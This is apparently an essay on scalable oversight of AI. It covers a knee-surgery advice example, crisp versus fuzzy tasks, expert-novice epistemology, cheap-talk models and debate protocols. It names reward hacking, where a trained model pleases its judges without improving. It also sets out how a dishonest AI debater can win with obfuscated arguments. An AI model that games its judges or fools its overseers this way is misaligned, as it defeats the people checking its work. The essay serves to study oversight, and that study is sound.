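# Does overseeing AI get harder in kind when its answers move from recall to judgment?

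## Facts, explanations and evaluations in one piece of advice

Overseeing an AI system means finding out whether its output is good and correcting the system when the output is bad. Part of this happens in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training then makes the better-rated kind of answer more likely. The rest happens in use, when someone decides whether to act on an AI's answer. In both cases, someone has to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

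Checking an AI's answer sometimes takes a minute with a reference book. But people also ask AI systems why sales fell last quarter, which of two job offers to take, or whether to have an operation, and the person checking the answer may have only her own judgment to compare with the AI's. Oversight may then just be slower and more expensive, or it may be a different kind of problem. Answers usually mix claims that can be checked with claims that can't, often in the same paragraph, so it helps to examine one answer claim by claim.

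### A sore knee

Suppose a woman of 54 has had an aching knee for months. She never injured it, and it doesn't lock. A scan shows a degenerative tear in the meniscus, the pad of cartilage that cushions the joint, and a surgeon has offered her an arthroscopic partial meniscectomy, a keyhole operation that trims the torn part away. She asks a chatbot whether to go ahead. The reply below is an invention, but it keeps to the published evidence:

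> A Finnish trial compared this operation with a sham operation in 146 people, and after ten years the two groups had about the same pain and function. The tear on your scan may well not be causing your knee pain. In five years your knee will probably feel much the same whether or not you have the surgery. I would do a proper course of physiotherapy and put off the operation.

The sentence about the trial is a factual claim, one that a record, a measurement or a calculation can settle, and she can settle it this afternoon. HealthDay's *Partial meniscectomy for degenerative tear shows no benefit at 10 years* (2026) reports that 146 people were randomised, 70 to the operation and 76 to the sham, and that 64 and 69 of them were still in the study at ten years. To judge how far to trust the result, she can read the investigators' *Statistical analysis plan for the 5-year and 10-year follow-up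 assessments*, which describes a design in which neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who had had which operation. The sentence is as close to a plain fact as medical advice gets, though it still involves a little judgment, since somebody had to decide how large a gap in pain scores counts as "about the same".

"The tear may well not be what makes your knee hurt" is an explanatory claim, a statement of why something happened or how it works. The reason this knee hurts isn't in any record. *Meniscus surgery is still widely performed*, a Dutch study, describes the usual case for operating, which is that the tear causes the pain mechanically. Two observations count against this. The symptoms that doctors attribute to a tear are a poor guide to whether there is one, and many people with knee osteoarthritis have torn menisci that cause no symptoms. The trial is also relevant,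 because if the tear caused the pain, removing it should help more than a sham operation.

But the same trial can be interpreted differently. The British Association for Surgery of the Knee, BASK (2026), points out that between 67 and 80 percent of the participants had worn cartilage visible through the arthroscope, although their X-rays had shown no signs of osteoarthritis. Perhaps the worn cartilage caused the pain, and trimming the meniscus could not have relieved it. Separating these explanations would probably take another trial that sorts patients by the state of their cartilage. That would take years, and the result would describe groups of patients rather than her own knee.

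The sentence about five years from now is a forecast, and she can check only half of it. She will find out how her knee feels after the choice she made, but not how it would have felt after the other one. A trial can compare the two choices, though again only for groups. Harvard Health's *Surgery for a torn meniscus appears to offer no benefit* reports that researchers found no significant difference in function, quality of life or pain after exercise over the first five years. *Knee Arthroscopic Surgery in Middle-Aged Patients With Meniscal Symptoms* (Sonesson, Springer and colleagues, 2024) notes that short- and medium-term studies had generally shown little or no effect in favour of surgery. The forecast is also qualified by "probably", which one knee can't show to be wrong, but a few hundred similar forecasts scored against what happened could.

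The remaining part of the advice, the recommendation, is an evaluative claim, meaning a statement that something is good, bad, important, appropriate or the best choice. She can look up what specialists advise. BASK says it has held since at least 2019 that surgery should not be the first treatment for such tears and that physiotherapy should come before it. This is useful, but it is other people's judgment on the same question. From here on, "independent check" means a way to test a claim without relying on another judgment of the same sort. Sources, tests, proof checkers and outcomes can all be independent checks.

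Specialists who accept the same numbers draw different advice from them. Teppo Järvinen, one of the trial's investigators, says in CBS News' *Common knee surgery may do more harm than good* (2026), "I don't know how I would defend this procedure at all." BASK calls the trial legitimate and important but still sees a place for the operation in patients with an unstable flap of cartilage whose knees keep catching after three to six months of physiotherapy. The two are partly talking about different patients, and deciding which patients are alike is itself a judgment. The outcome won't settle the advice either, because if she puts off surgery and the pain fades, it might have faded anyway. Only she can answer part of the question, such as how much she minds another winter of limping.

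The recommendation is still not arbitrary, because it rests mostly on the trial. A woman who had never heard of the trial would have much less reason to follow the advice. But the last step, from the evidence to "put it off", has no check. This case is also unusually favorable, since few of the choices that people bring to a chatbot have a sham-controlled trial behind them.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

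AI researchers distinguish between crisp and fuzzy tasks, a distinction that cuts across the types of claim. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, wrote about it in 2024 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use it in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. A crisp task has clear criteria of success on which experts agree, like proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. One of the paper's examples is working out what a research paper implies. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues treat crisp and fuzzy as ends of a spectrum.

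Fuzzy does not mean hard to supervise, though, and this is the more useful half of their account. Recognising a bus in a picture is a fuzzy task. Nobody can write down exactly what makes something a bus, yet almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains one, so people can correct a model that gets it wrong. Bowkis and colleagues put ordinary writing in the same group. They keep "hard to supervise" for tasks on which human judgment of the output is systematically flawed. (Usage varies. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, defines fuzzy tasks as those for which good training signals are hard to produce. Labels for pictures of buses are cheap, so on that definition the bus hardly counts as fuzzy at all.)

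Adding judges helps when their errors are random, but not when the judges are systematically wrong. Suppose eleven judges vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 percent of the time. The majority is then right about 75 percent of the time, and adding more judges brings that figure closer to 100 percent. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, because the question misleads people in a consistent way, the majority of eleven is right about 25 percent of the time. Adding judges with the same bias makes this worse, so the remedy has to be something else.

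Bowkis and colleagues give a historical example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence for it. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. The knee operation may be a smaller example of the same problem. It was well established before the evidence against it built up, which suggests but doesn't prove that surgeons' judgment was biased in its favor.

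### Long proofs and short advice

An answer can be easy to check even when it is hard to produce or read. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No one could have read it in a day, but the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

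The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof was checked. Dozens of people compiled the whole library without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the library's final theorem exactly matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Several proof checkers, some written by outside contributors and in different programming languages, then checked the raw proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he ran a second, independently written checker, which passed all 1,484,729 declarations that the results depend on. The guide he was still writing for human readers had reached 265 pages and relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

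People still had to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had confirmed that it does, and the statement is much less to inspect than 17 million lines. The checkers establish only whether the theorem is true. Work had barely begun on the explanatory question of why it is true and the evaluative question of which new ideas will matter.

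The advice "put off the operation" is easy to read, and a model can produce it in a moment, but no program can check it. Much of the optimism about overseeing AI draws on problems like Sudoku, where filling in the grid is slow and checking it is quick. With advice, checking can easily take longer than writing.

### Getting help with the checking

The judge is the person or model that decides whether an AI's answer is right, or which of two answers is better. In the example, the judge is the patient. In training, it might be a contractor comparing two replies about knees, or another model that imitates such contractors. A judge's mistakes do more harm in training because the AI being trained learns from them. It may learn to score well with the judge without doing the task any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

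Scalable oversight covers methods for letting people or weaker models supervise AI on work they could not reliably evaluate unaided. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of one model writing a large program and a second model pointing to a line and an input that triggers a bug in it. A person who would never have found the bug can then confirm it. Leike's general principle is that evaluation is easier than generation, and he thinks it holds very widely, for smartphones and sports as well as code. He is less sure about economic policy, and wonders whether anyone has a good system for working out which policies are good.

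Debate is a protocol in which two AIs argue before a judge, either for opposing answers or as proposer and critic. For the knee, one model would argue for operating and the other for waiting, and each would attack the weakest point in the other's case. The judge doesn't have to master orthopaedics. The debate may narrow to a question she can look up, such as whether the trial admitted patients with true mechanical locking (it did not). A member of Leike's audience said he often couldn't follow what physicists told him about quantum gravity, so he had learned to get two of them to argue with each other. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debates reliably narrow to a question that easy.

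Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, possibly the wrong one, and the judge hears no opponent. This is roughly the position of anyone who asks one chatbot for advice. The comparison is needed because a judge might do well after a debate just from having an AI's help. The difference between judges' results under the two protocols shows what the opponent added.

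### Three tests for a difference in kind

What would it take for judgment to be a different kind of problem for an overseer, and not just a more expensive one? Three questions can be put to any type of claim:

1. Is there an independent check?
2. Does more time, help or expertise reduce the judge's error?
3. Does agreement among judges track being right?

These are the check test, the help test and the agreement test. If the answer to all three is no, the difference is one of kind, because more resources would not bring an overseer closer to the truth. If the answers are yes, but only slowly or with a lot of resources, the difference is one of degree. Mixed answers fall in between, and it then matters which tests were answered no.

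The patient's recommendation gets a mixed result on the three tests. Its last step has no independent check. Help probably does reduce her error, since learning that many torn menisci cause no pain would remove one bad reason for surgery. The history of the operation gives little reason to expect agreement. Overall, the recommendation is much harder to check than the results of a trial. Fields also differ. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), says human evaluation has a decent record in sciences like biology and physics, or at least a better one than in philosophy and futurism.

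The help and agreement tests both depend on which answers are right or wrong, so anyone who runs them needs an answer key, the set of correct answers used to score the judges. Where answers can't be checked independently, there is usually no key, and researchers have to use stand-ins. Bowkis and colleagues propose tasks that are easy for an expert to supervise but hard for a layperson, so that the expert can supply the key, or completed research problems whose results came too late for the model to have trained on them. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike favours planting a flaw in an answer and seeing whether the judge can spot it, though he warns that planted flaws are hard to make natural.

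Human judgment can also serve as the answer key. Anthropic's TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, takes its labels from experienced researchers' preferences. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with those labels 77 percent of the time. Such a benchmark can show whether a model's taste matches the researchers' but not whether the researchers are right, so it is irrelevant to the agreement test. Most experiments that are relevant to that test use questions somebody already knew how to check. Applying their results to advice like the patient's assumes that judges make similar mistakes in both cases.

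## Theories of when a layperson can check an expert

The patient with the sore knee faces a problem that Socrates raises in Plato's *Charmides*, where he asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman poses a modern version. Two experts disagree, and a novice has to decide which of them to believe. She has no opinions of her own in the field, or none she trusts, and no time to become an expert herself. Goldman asks whether she can still have good reasons for her choice.

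Goldman thinks a layperson can sometimes check an expert. He calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if novices can too. He points out that an esoteric statement can become exoteric. His example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 a layperson could only guess whether this was right, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to tell. Similarly, a customer who has no idea why her air conditioning failed can tell when it runs again. If someone is repeatedly right about such things, a novice can conclude that he knows something she doesn't, even without learning how he does it.

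Where nothing so convenient is available, she has to go by indirect signs. Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of the experts by "meta-experts", including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

The experts' arguments give a novice limited help, because a novice can't judge many of the premises or whether they support the conclusion. A novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which Goldman counts as a real but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He is warier of quick and smooth replies, which a practised debater or a well-coached witness can produce without knowing more. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly on nearly every subject, including subjects they get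 wrong, so the speed and smoothness of their replies are almost no evidence of expertise.

Agreement from other experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. If an expert accepts a claim 80 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent when it is false, her acceptance should move a novice from even odds to 80 percent confidence. A second expert with the same record, who reached her view separately, should raise that to about 94 percent. But if the second expert follows the first 40 percent of the time, and is just as likely to do so when the claim is false as when it is true, her agreement adds nothing and the novice should stay at 80 percent. Agreement between two chatbots that learned from much the same text may add almost as little, and agreement between two copies of one chatbot adds even less.

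On experts' interests, Goldman cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38 percent of reports with nonprofit sponsors and 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. A novice can often find out who paid for a report, but she will have much more trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares, because the other experts and the people who award credentials will have it too.

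Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. An expert with a proven record can also train other people and vouch for them, which gives the novice evidence about them too. But a juror listening to two expert witnesses can't look up how often each has been right, and Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, agrees with him that novices have little prospect of settling the disputed issue themselves, but proposes dropping the problem instead of solving it.

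### Fields with no test for outsiders

A track record helps a novice only if she can judge at least some of the results. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen considers fields where she can't. He calls a field subtle if it offers no test of expertise that an outsider could apply, and isolated if it has no links to a field that does offer one. A field that is both is a cognitive island. Particle physics is subtle, but it isn't an island, because nuclear engineers depend on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works. His most likely candidates for islands are morality and aesthetics, though he doesn't argue for them at length, and he allows that isolation comes in degrees.

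Michael Cholbi argued that expert moral advice is useless because the people who need it can't recognise it. Nguyen replies that nearly everyone falls somewhere between being unable to recognise good advice and not needing it. Someone with partial ability can still recognise a better judge. One of Nguyen's examples is a friend who takes moments to reach moral conclusions that take him a month. Another is an academic adviser whose arguments keep changing his mind.

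The check then depends entirely on the layperson's partial ability. A person whose moral sense is badly flawed will pick advisers with the same flaw, and their agreement will make him more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. He also accepts Sarah McGrath's point that morality has no uncontroversial test of whose judgment is sound, comparable to an eye test. Conservatives and progressives can't settle an argument by consulting moral experts, because they would choose different ones.

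AI training could produce the same loop. Suppose a company hires raters whose judgments match its own and trains a model to give answers they rate highly. The model's answers will then match the judgments of both the raters and the company. In a field with no outside test, they would match just as well if all of them were wrong.

Psychologists have approached the question from the expert's side, by asking when experience produces skill. Daniel Kahneman had documented errors of intuition for much of his career, while Gary Klein had studied people with impressive intuition, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they mostly agree, and conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through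 long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Stock pickers may have just as much experience, but the stock market lacks the regularities they would need to develop the same kind of skill.

Confidence is a poor guide in either case. Experts may also be good at only some of the tasks their job involves. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and Kahneman and Klein think such "fractionated" expertise is the rule. A reviewer should therefore ask how an adviser, whether a person or an AI model, has done on the kind of task in question.

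Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he was infecting them. RLHF has a milder version of this problem. Raters give prompt, clear feedback on how advice reads, but nobody reports back on whether it worked. Training on this feedback can lead to reward hacking.

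Some expert error comes from inconsistency, which is easier to fix. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgments with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and about equally well in 65, and the clinicians did better in 8. In an experiment by Lewis Goldberg, statistical models of individual clinicians' judgments were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because a model treats the same case the same way every time. This is a partial yes on the help test. But researchers needed the patients' real diagnoses or outcomes to find this out, and a model of a biased judge will be consistently biased.

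### Why an evaluative claim may resist checking

The recommendation to put off the operation fails the last step of the check test. An evaluative claim can fail that test because there is no fact to check, because the fact depends on the values of the person asking, or because nobody can find out what the fact is. A reviewer should respond differently in each case.

Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* is the standard source for the idea that there may be no fact of the matter. Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, Felicity thinks the reverse, and both have spent enough time with the paintings. One argument that this can't happen is that if Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing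 something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made one.

Kölbel treats truth as relative to a perspective, so that each side's belief in a disagreement can be true from that side's perspective. Not everyone will accept this, but if he is right about a topic, a reviewer who marks an answer wrong is only reporting her own taste, and averaging over many reviewers measures popularity. Disagreement among reviewers wouldn't be a warning sign either. *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to change its mind. The paper presents this as a difficulty for relativists, since people normally expect a disagreement to give them some reason to reconsider. Reviewers can still look for ordinary mistakes, which people make even about matters of taste. In one of Kölbel's examples, a man ranks one film star above another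 only because he has forgotten what the second one looked like.

"This job is the better one for you" may well be true or false, but which it is depends on what the person asking cares about. Kölbel considers a similar view of taste, on which "Matisse is better" just means "I prefer Matisse". He rejects it because someone can look at more paintings and decide that she was wrong about Matisse, even though she was right that she had preferred him. The view seems more plausible for personal advice. If it holds there, an independent check may exist, but the reviewer doesn't have it. A contractor rating the answer about the knee doesn't know how much the patient minds limping. The contractor can check whether the answer included a question about this, or explained how the recommendation would change with her priorities. An answer key with one correct recommendation for all patients would penalise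 the better answers.

The remaining possibility is a fact that no one can check. Once people agree on how to measure child poverty, there is an answer to which of two policies would reduce it more over thirty years, but nobody can try both policies over the same thirty years. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, argues that in some disagreements of the kind Kölbel describes, one side believes something false even though both followed the proper norms for forming beliefs. Disagreement in such cases shows that somebody is wrong, but agreement is less reassuring, since on a hard-to-supervise task everyone may share a mistake that never comes to light. The reviewer's best option is probably to check how the same judges did on similar questions with known answers.

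From the outside, all of these look like persistent disagreement. One way to start separating them is to give both sides the same facts and have them state their priorities. If the dispute disappears, it was about facts or values. If it continues, it may still be unclear whether there is no fact to find or only an inaccessible one. Some of the dispute between Järvinen and BASK about the knee operation might disappear this way. Finding out how often experts disagree about AI answers in practice requires measurement.

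### Testing an explanation against its rivals

Different explanations can fit all the observations equally well, so one that fits can still be wrong. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Say a shop's sales fell in the quarter when it raised some of its prices and a competitor opened nearby. A chatbot can write a persuasive paragraph for either cause, and the fall in sales doesn't favour one over the other.

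To tell the two explanations apart, the owner has to find something that one predicts and the other doesn't. If the higher prices caused the drop, sales should have fallen mainly on the items that became more expensive. If the competitor caused it, sales should have fallen on whatever both shops sell, including items whose prices never changed. She can check this in her own sales records, without understanding retail better than the chatbot does or judging which paragraph sounded more convincing.

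A failed prediction seldom refutes an explanation conclusively, because every prediction also relies on background assumptions. Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. Someone who still blames the torn meniscus after the Finnish trial can point to the participants' worn cartilage. That reply is fair because it leads to a new prediction, that the operation should beat the sham in patients with healthy cartilage. A reply that leads to no new prediction only protects the explanation from evidence.

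A reviewer can therefore ask an AI, before either of them has looked at the data, which observation would distinguish its explanation from the best alternative. An AI that has already seen the data can fit an explanation to it. Sometimes no such observation is available. If the shop had raised every price by the same amount on the day the competitor opened, its own records might never separate the two causes, though records from another branch might. Explanatory claims therefore often have an independent check, but the reviewer can't always carry it out.

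### What a listener learns from an interested adviser

So far the adviser has been trying to help, but economists have also studied advisers who want something from the listener. Their results depend heavily on whether the adviser can prove what he says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into two branches. In the branch that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, information is verifiable, so an adviser can withhold it but can't lie. In the other, which economists call cheap talk, he can say anything without penalty.

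In one model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers assume that anything a salesman leaves out is unfavourable to his product. To see why they are right, suppose that quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each salesman can prove his product's quality for free. If every salesman kept quiet, buyers would expect a quality of 0.5, so anyone with a better product would show his proof. Those still silent would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would show theirs too, and so on until only a salesman with the worst possible product stayed silent. Buyers can therefore learn the quality of every product without investigating it themselves, as long as they assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

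This depends on the buyers knowing that the salesman has the proof. If there is an even chance that he has no information about quality, then in the same example every informed salesman whose product quality is below about 0.41 stays silent and passes for an uninformed one. The proof also has to be genuine. A chatbot can invent a citation, so a cited source counts as verifiable only if somebody is willing to open it.

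Now suppose the adviser cannot prove anything. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that an adviser whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will in effect report only which interval the truth lies in. The result is easiest to see in the uniform-quadratic case. The true value again lies between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only the adviser sees it. The listener chooses a number and wants it to equal the true value. The adviser wants it to exceed the true value by a fixed bias *b*, here 0.05. Each loses the square of the distance between the listener's choice and the number they wanted, and both know this whole setup.

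The listener can't trust exact reports, because if she did, the adviser would add 0.05 to each one. Rough categories can still be credible, because exaggerating would mean moving up a whole category, which may overshoot even what the adviser wants. When the true number is on the boundary between two categories, he must be indifferent between them. The listener responds to each category by choosing its midpoint, so at a boundary the adviser's preferred number must be halfway between the two midpoints. Each category must therefore be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.2.

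With three intervals, the widths are *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4. They add up to 1, so *w* is about 0.13, and the cut-offs are at about 0.13 and 0.47. With four intervals, the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2, which is more than 1, so the maximum is three messages.

| Message | True value | Listener's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

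If the true value is 0.47, for instance, the adviser wants the listener to choose 0.52, which is equally far from the choices 0.30 and 0.73.

On average the listener misses the true value by about 0.10, compared with 0.25 without advice. "High" covers more than half of the range, so the advice is vaguest in the direction the adviser would like to exaggerate. If she could commit to doing exactly what the adviser wanted, she would miss by only 0.05, so her suspicion, though justified, leads to a larger error than the bias alone would.

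An adviser with a smaller bias can convey more. At a bias of 0.01 there can be seven messages, while at 0.25 or above talk conveys nothing. Three is only an upper limit. Columbia University lecture notes state the general theorem that if a given number of intervals is possible, so is every smaller number. There can even be a single interval, where the listener ignores the adviser and he has no reason to say anything useful. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) adds that talk is always uninformative if the adviser wants the same choice whatever the truth is. Milgrom's salesman is in much the same position, since he always wants the buyer to think well of his product. The buyer learns everything if he can prove his claims, but nothing from what he says if he can't.

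These numbers are illustrative and don't measure any real adviser, but the contrast between provable and unprovable claims doesn't depend on their exact values. The model assumes one adviser, one question and one dimension, and a listener who knows the direction and size of the adviser's bias. People who consult a chatbot know neither, and it isn't clear that a chatbot chooses its words strategically. But training a chatbot to win approval would give it something like a bias.

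A listener can check more when the same adviser answers many questions. If she knows that the true values are spread evenly, she can notice that his reports cluster at the top, even if she never learns any of those values. Teachers who grade on a curve rely on the same idea. This check can reveal that his reports are skewed overall, but not that he has put the wrong cases at the top. To detect that, she has to learn some of the true values later.

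Reputation, too, works mostly when the listener later learns how things turned out, since otherwise the adviser has little to fear. It can also backfire when an adviser who is anxious not to look biased withholds true advice because a biased adviser would have given it too.

A second adviser can help the listener check the first. If both know the true value and report separately, the listener can respond to any mismatch with a choice that neither adviser likes, so neither gains by being the only one to exaggerate. This fails if the advisers coordinate, and it becomes unreliable if they are slightly unsure of the truth, because honest reports will then differ. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which advisers reveal less when there are more of them, which can leave the listener worse off. Debate between AIs also uses a second adviser, and its theory borrows from interactive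 proofs in computer science.

### The case for a difference of degree

Most judgments contain parts that can be tested, and testing those parts helps with the rest. In the cheap-talk example, suppose the listener can check for herself whether the true value is above or below 0.5. The adviser can then send two useful messages within each half, and the listener's average miss falls from about 0.10 with advice alone to about 0.07. With the check alone it would be about 0.125, so the adviser's unprovable advice is still useful.

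Nguyen's islands differ in how isolated they are for a similar reason. Many fields have at least a weak link to something outsiders can see, and the knee recommendation has a strong one. A reviewer could check most of what the advice depends on by looking up the Finnish trial, comparing the advice about physiotherapy with other trials and asking the patient about her priorities.

This argument has two weak points. The adviser often chooses which testable facts to mention, and a selection of true facts can mislead. The testable facts also may not settle the question. If two surgeons agree about every clinical trial but give the same patient different advice, checking the trials won't help her choose between them.

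A reviewer can find out which situation she is in by asking the adviser what finding would reverse the recommendation. If the advice is against a knee operation, the obvious answer is a good trial in which patients like her did better with the operation than with a sham. Someone choosing between two job offers who already knows the pay, the hours and the people may get no answer.

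## What the theory of debate assumes about human judgment

Debate between AIs is supposed to help even a judge who knows little about the subject. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes it as a way to get advice safely from very capable ones. Computer scientists have since proved theorems about what a judge can verify through debate, and nearly all of these theorems assume that the judge's own rulings are correct.

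### Following one disagreement to the bottom

In the basic game, two AIs, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks one winner, the AI that said the most useful true things. Irving and colleagues use the example of where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side sees no way to change the judge's mind.

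The possible points and replies about Alaska and Bali form a huge tree, but the debate follows a single path down it, so nobody has to list everything relevant. That path is informative because each AI had every reason to choose its strongest reply. Similarly, an amateur Go player who can't evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score after two professionals have played, and the winner is probably the better player.

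For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion, and Bob thinks her total is wrong. Alice must then say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If they do and the total is wrong, at least one of the figures is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about forty rounds they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge then checks.

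Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve. A judge who hears from one AI can settle questions whose answers are quick to check, such as Sudoku puzzles. If she hears a debate between two perfect players, she can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomical amount of time. They call this an analogy, since the judge in the theorem is a fast algorithm that never makes a mistake. The proposal also relies on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which they say only experiments can settle.

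### The judge as an oracle

No program can compute whether a clause in a contract is acceptable. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) includes such questions in the theory by treating human judgment as an oracle. In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers a question in one step. Here the oracle is a person or a group of raters. Their answers can't be wrong within the theory, because they define what "correct" means.

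The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation and the judge needs far less. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the work, so a thousand-page contract needs no more of them than a ten-page one. However, Alice has to produce an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time.

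People don't always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow the oracle to be random. Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan for the review excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, and whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgment. When Alice excludes a study, she has to say how likely a person is to call it clearly flawed, perhaps 75 percent. If Bob objects, the question goes to raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75 percent. (The number of judgments stays small only if slight shifts in the raters' answers don't add up to a large shift in the conclusion.)

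This procedure doesn't test whether the study is flawed. If most raters share a misconception about statistics, an honest Alice has to predict the misconception. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are aware of this gap and list the case of an oracle that answers some questions wrongly as an open problem.

Later work made the judge's task look even smaller. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation with about a million simple logical steps. Bob can name a faulty step with 20 bits (zeros or ones). The judge reads those, then looks up Alice's result for that step and the two inputs it depends on, for a total of 23 bits. For a calculation with a billion steps, the judge would read 33 bits. The paper proves that about this much reading, which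 grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide.

This is a striking result about reading time, but the judge only checks a logical step against a known rule. Judging correctly whether a study has a clear flaw might take a week, even though that ruling also takes only one bit to write down.

### Arguments that nobody can untangle

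The 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. When their computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can use what Beth Barnes in 2020 called obfuscated arguments. These break an easy question into parts so hard that the opponent can't find the false one, even when both debaters know one is false.

Say Alice claims that a certain thousand-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that she is wrong. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into a hundred ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. If all hundred statements were true, the number would be prime, so one of them must be false. But to find out which, Bob would have to find the factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for numbers this large. He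 has to guess, with about a one in a hundred chance of picking the right range. Even if he does, Alice can divide that range into a hundred more. He will almost certainly dispute a true statement, and Alice will win.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments arose naturally in Barnes's earlier experiments. Their remedy is to have Bob assign a probability to each of Alice's statements instead of finding the flaw. Alice then has to pick a statement where his figure is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can say that each range has a 99 percent chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't show that any of his figures is unreasonable. A one percent doubt about each of a hundred statements is enough to undermine a conclusion that needs all of them to be true.

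The trouble is that Bob could sink a correct argument of the same shape in the same way. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one that small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't overturn. For a piece of software, she might supply so many overlapping tests that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. If she has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. (The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability wrongly.)

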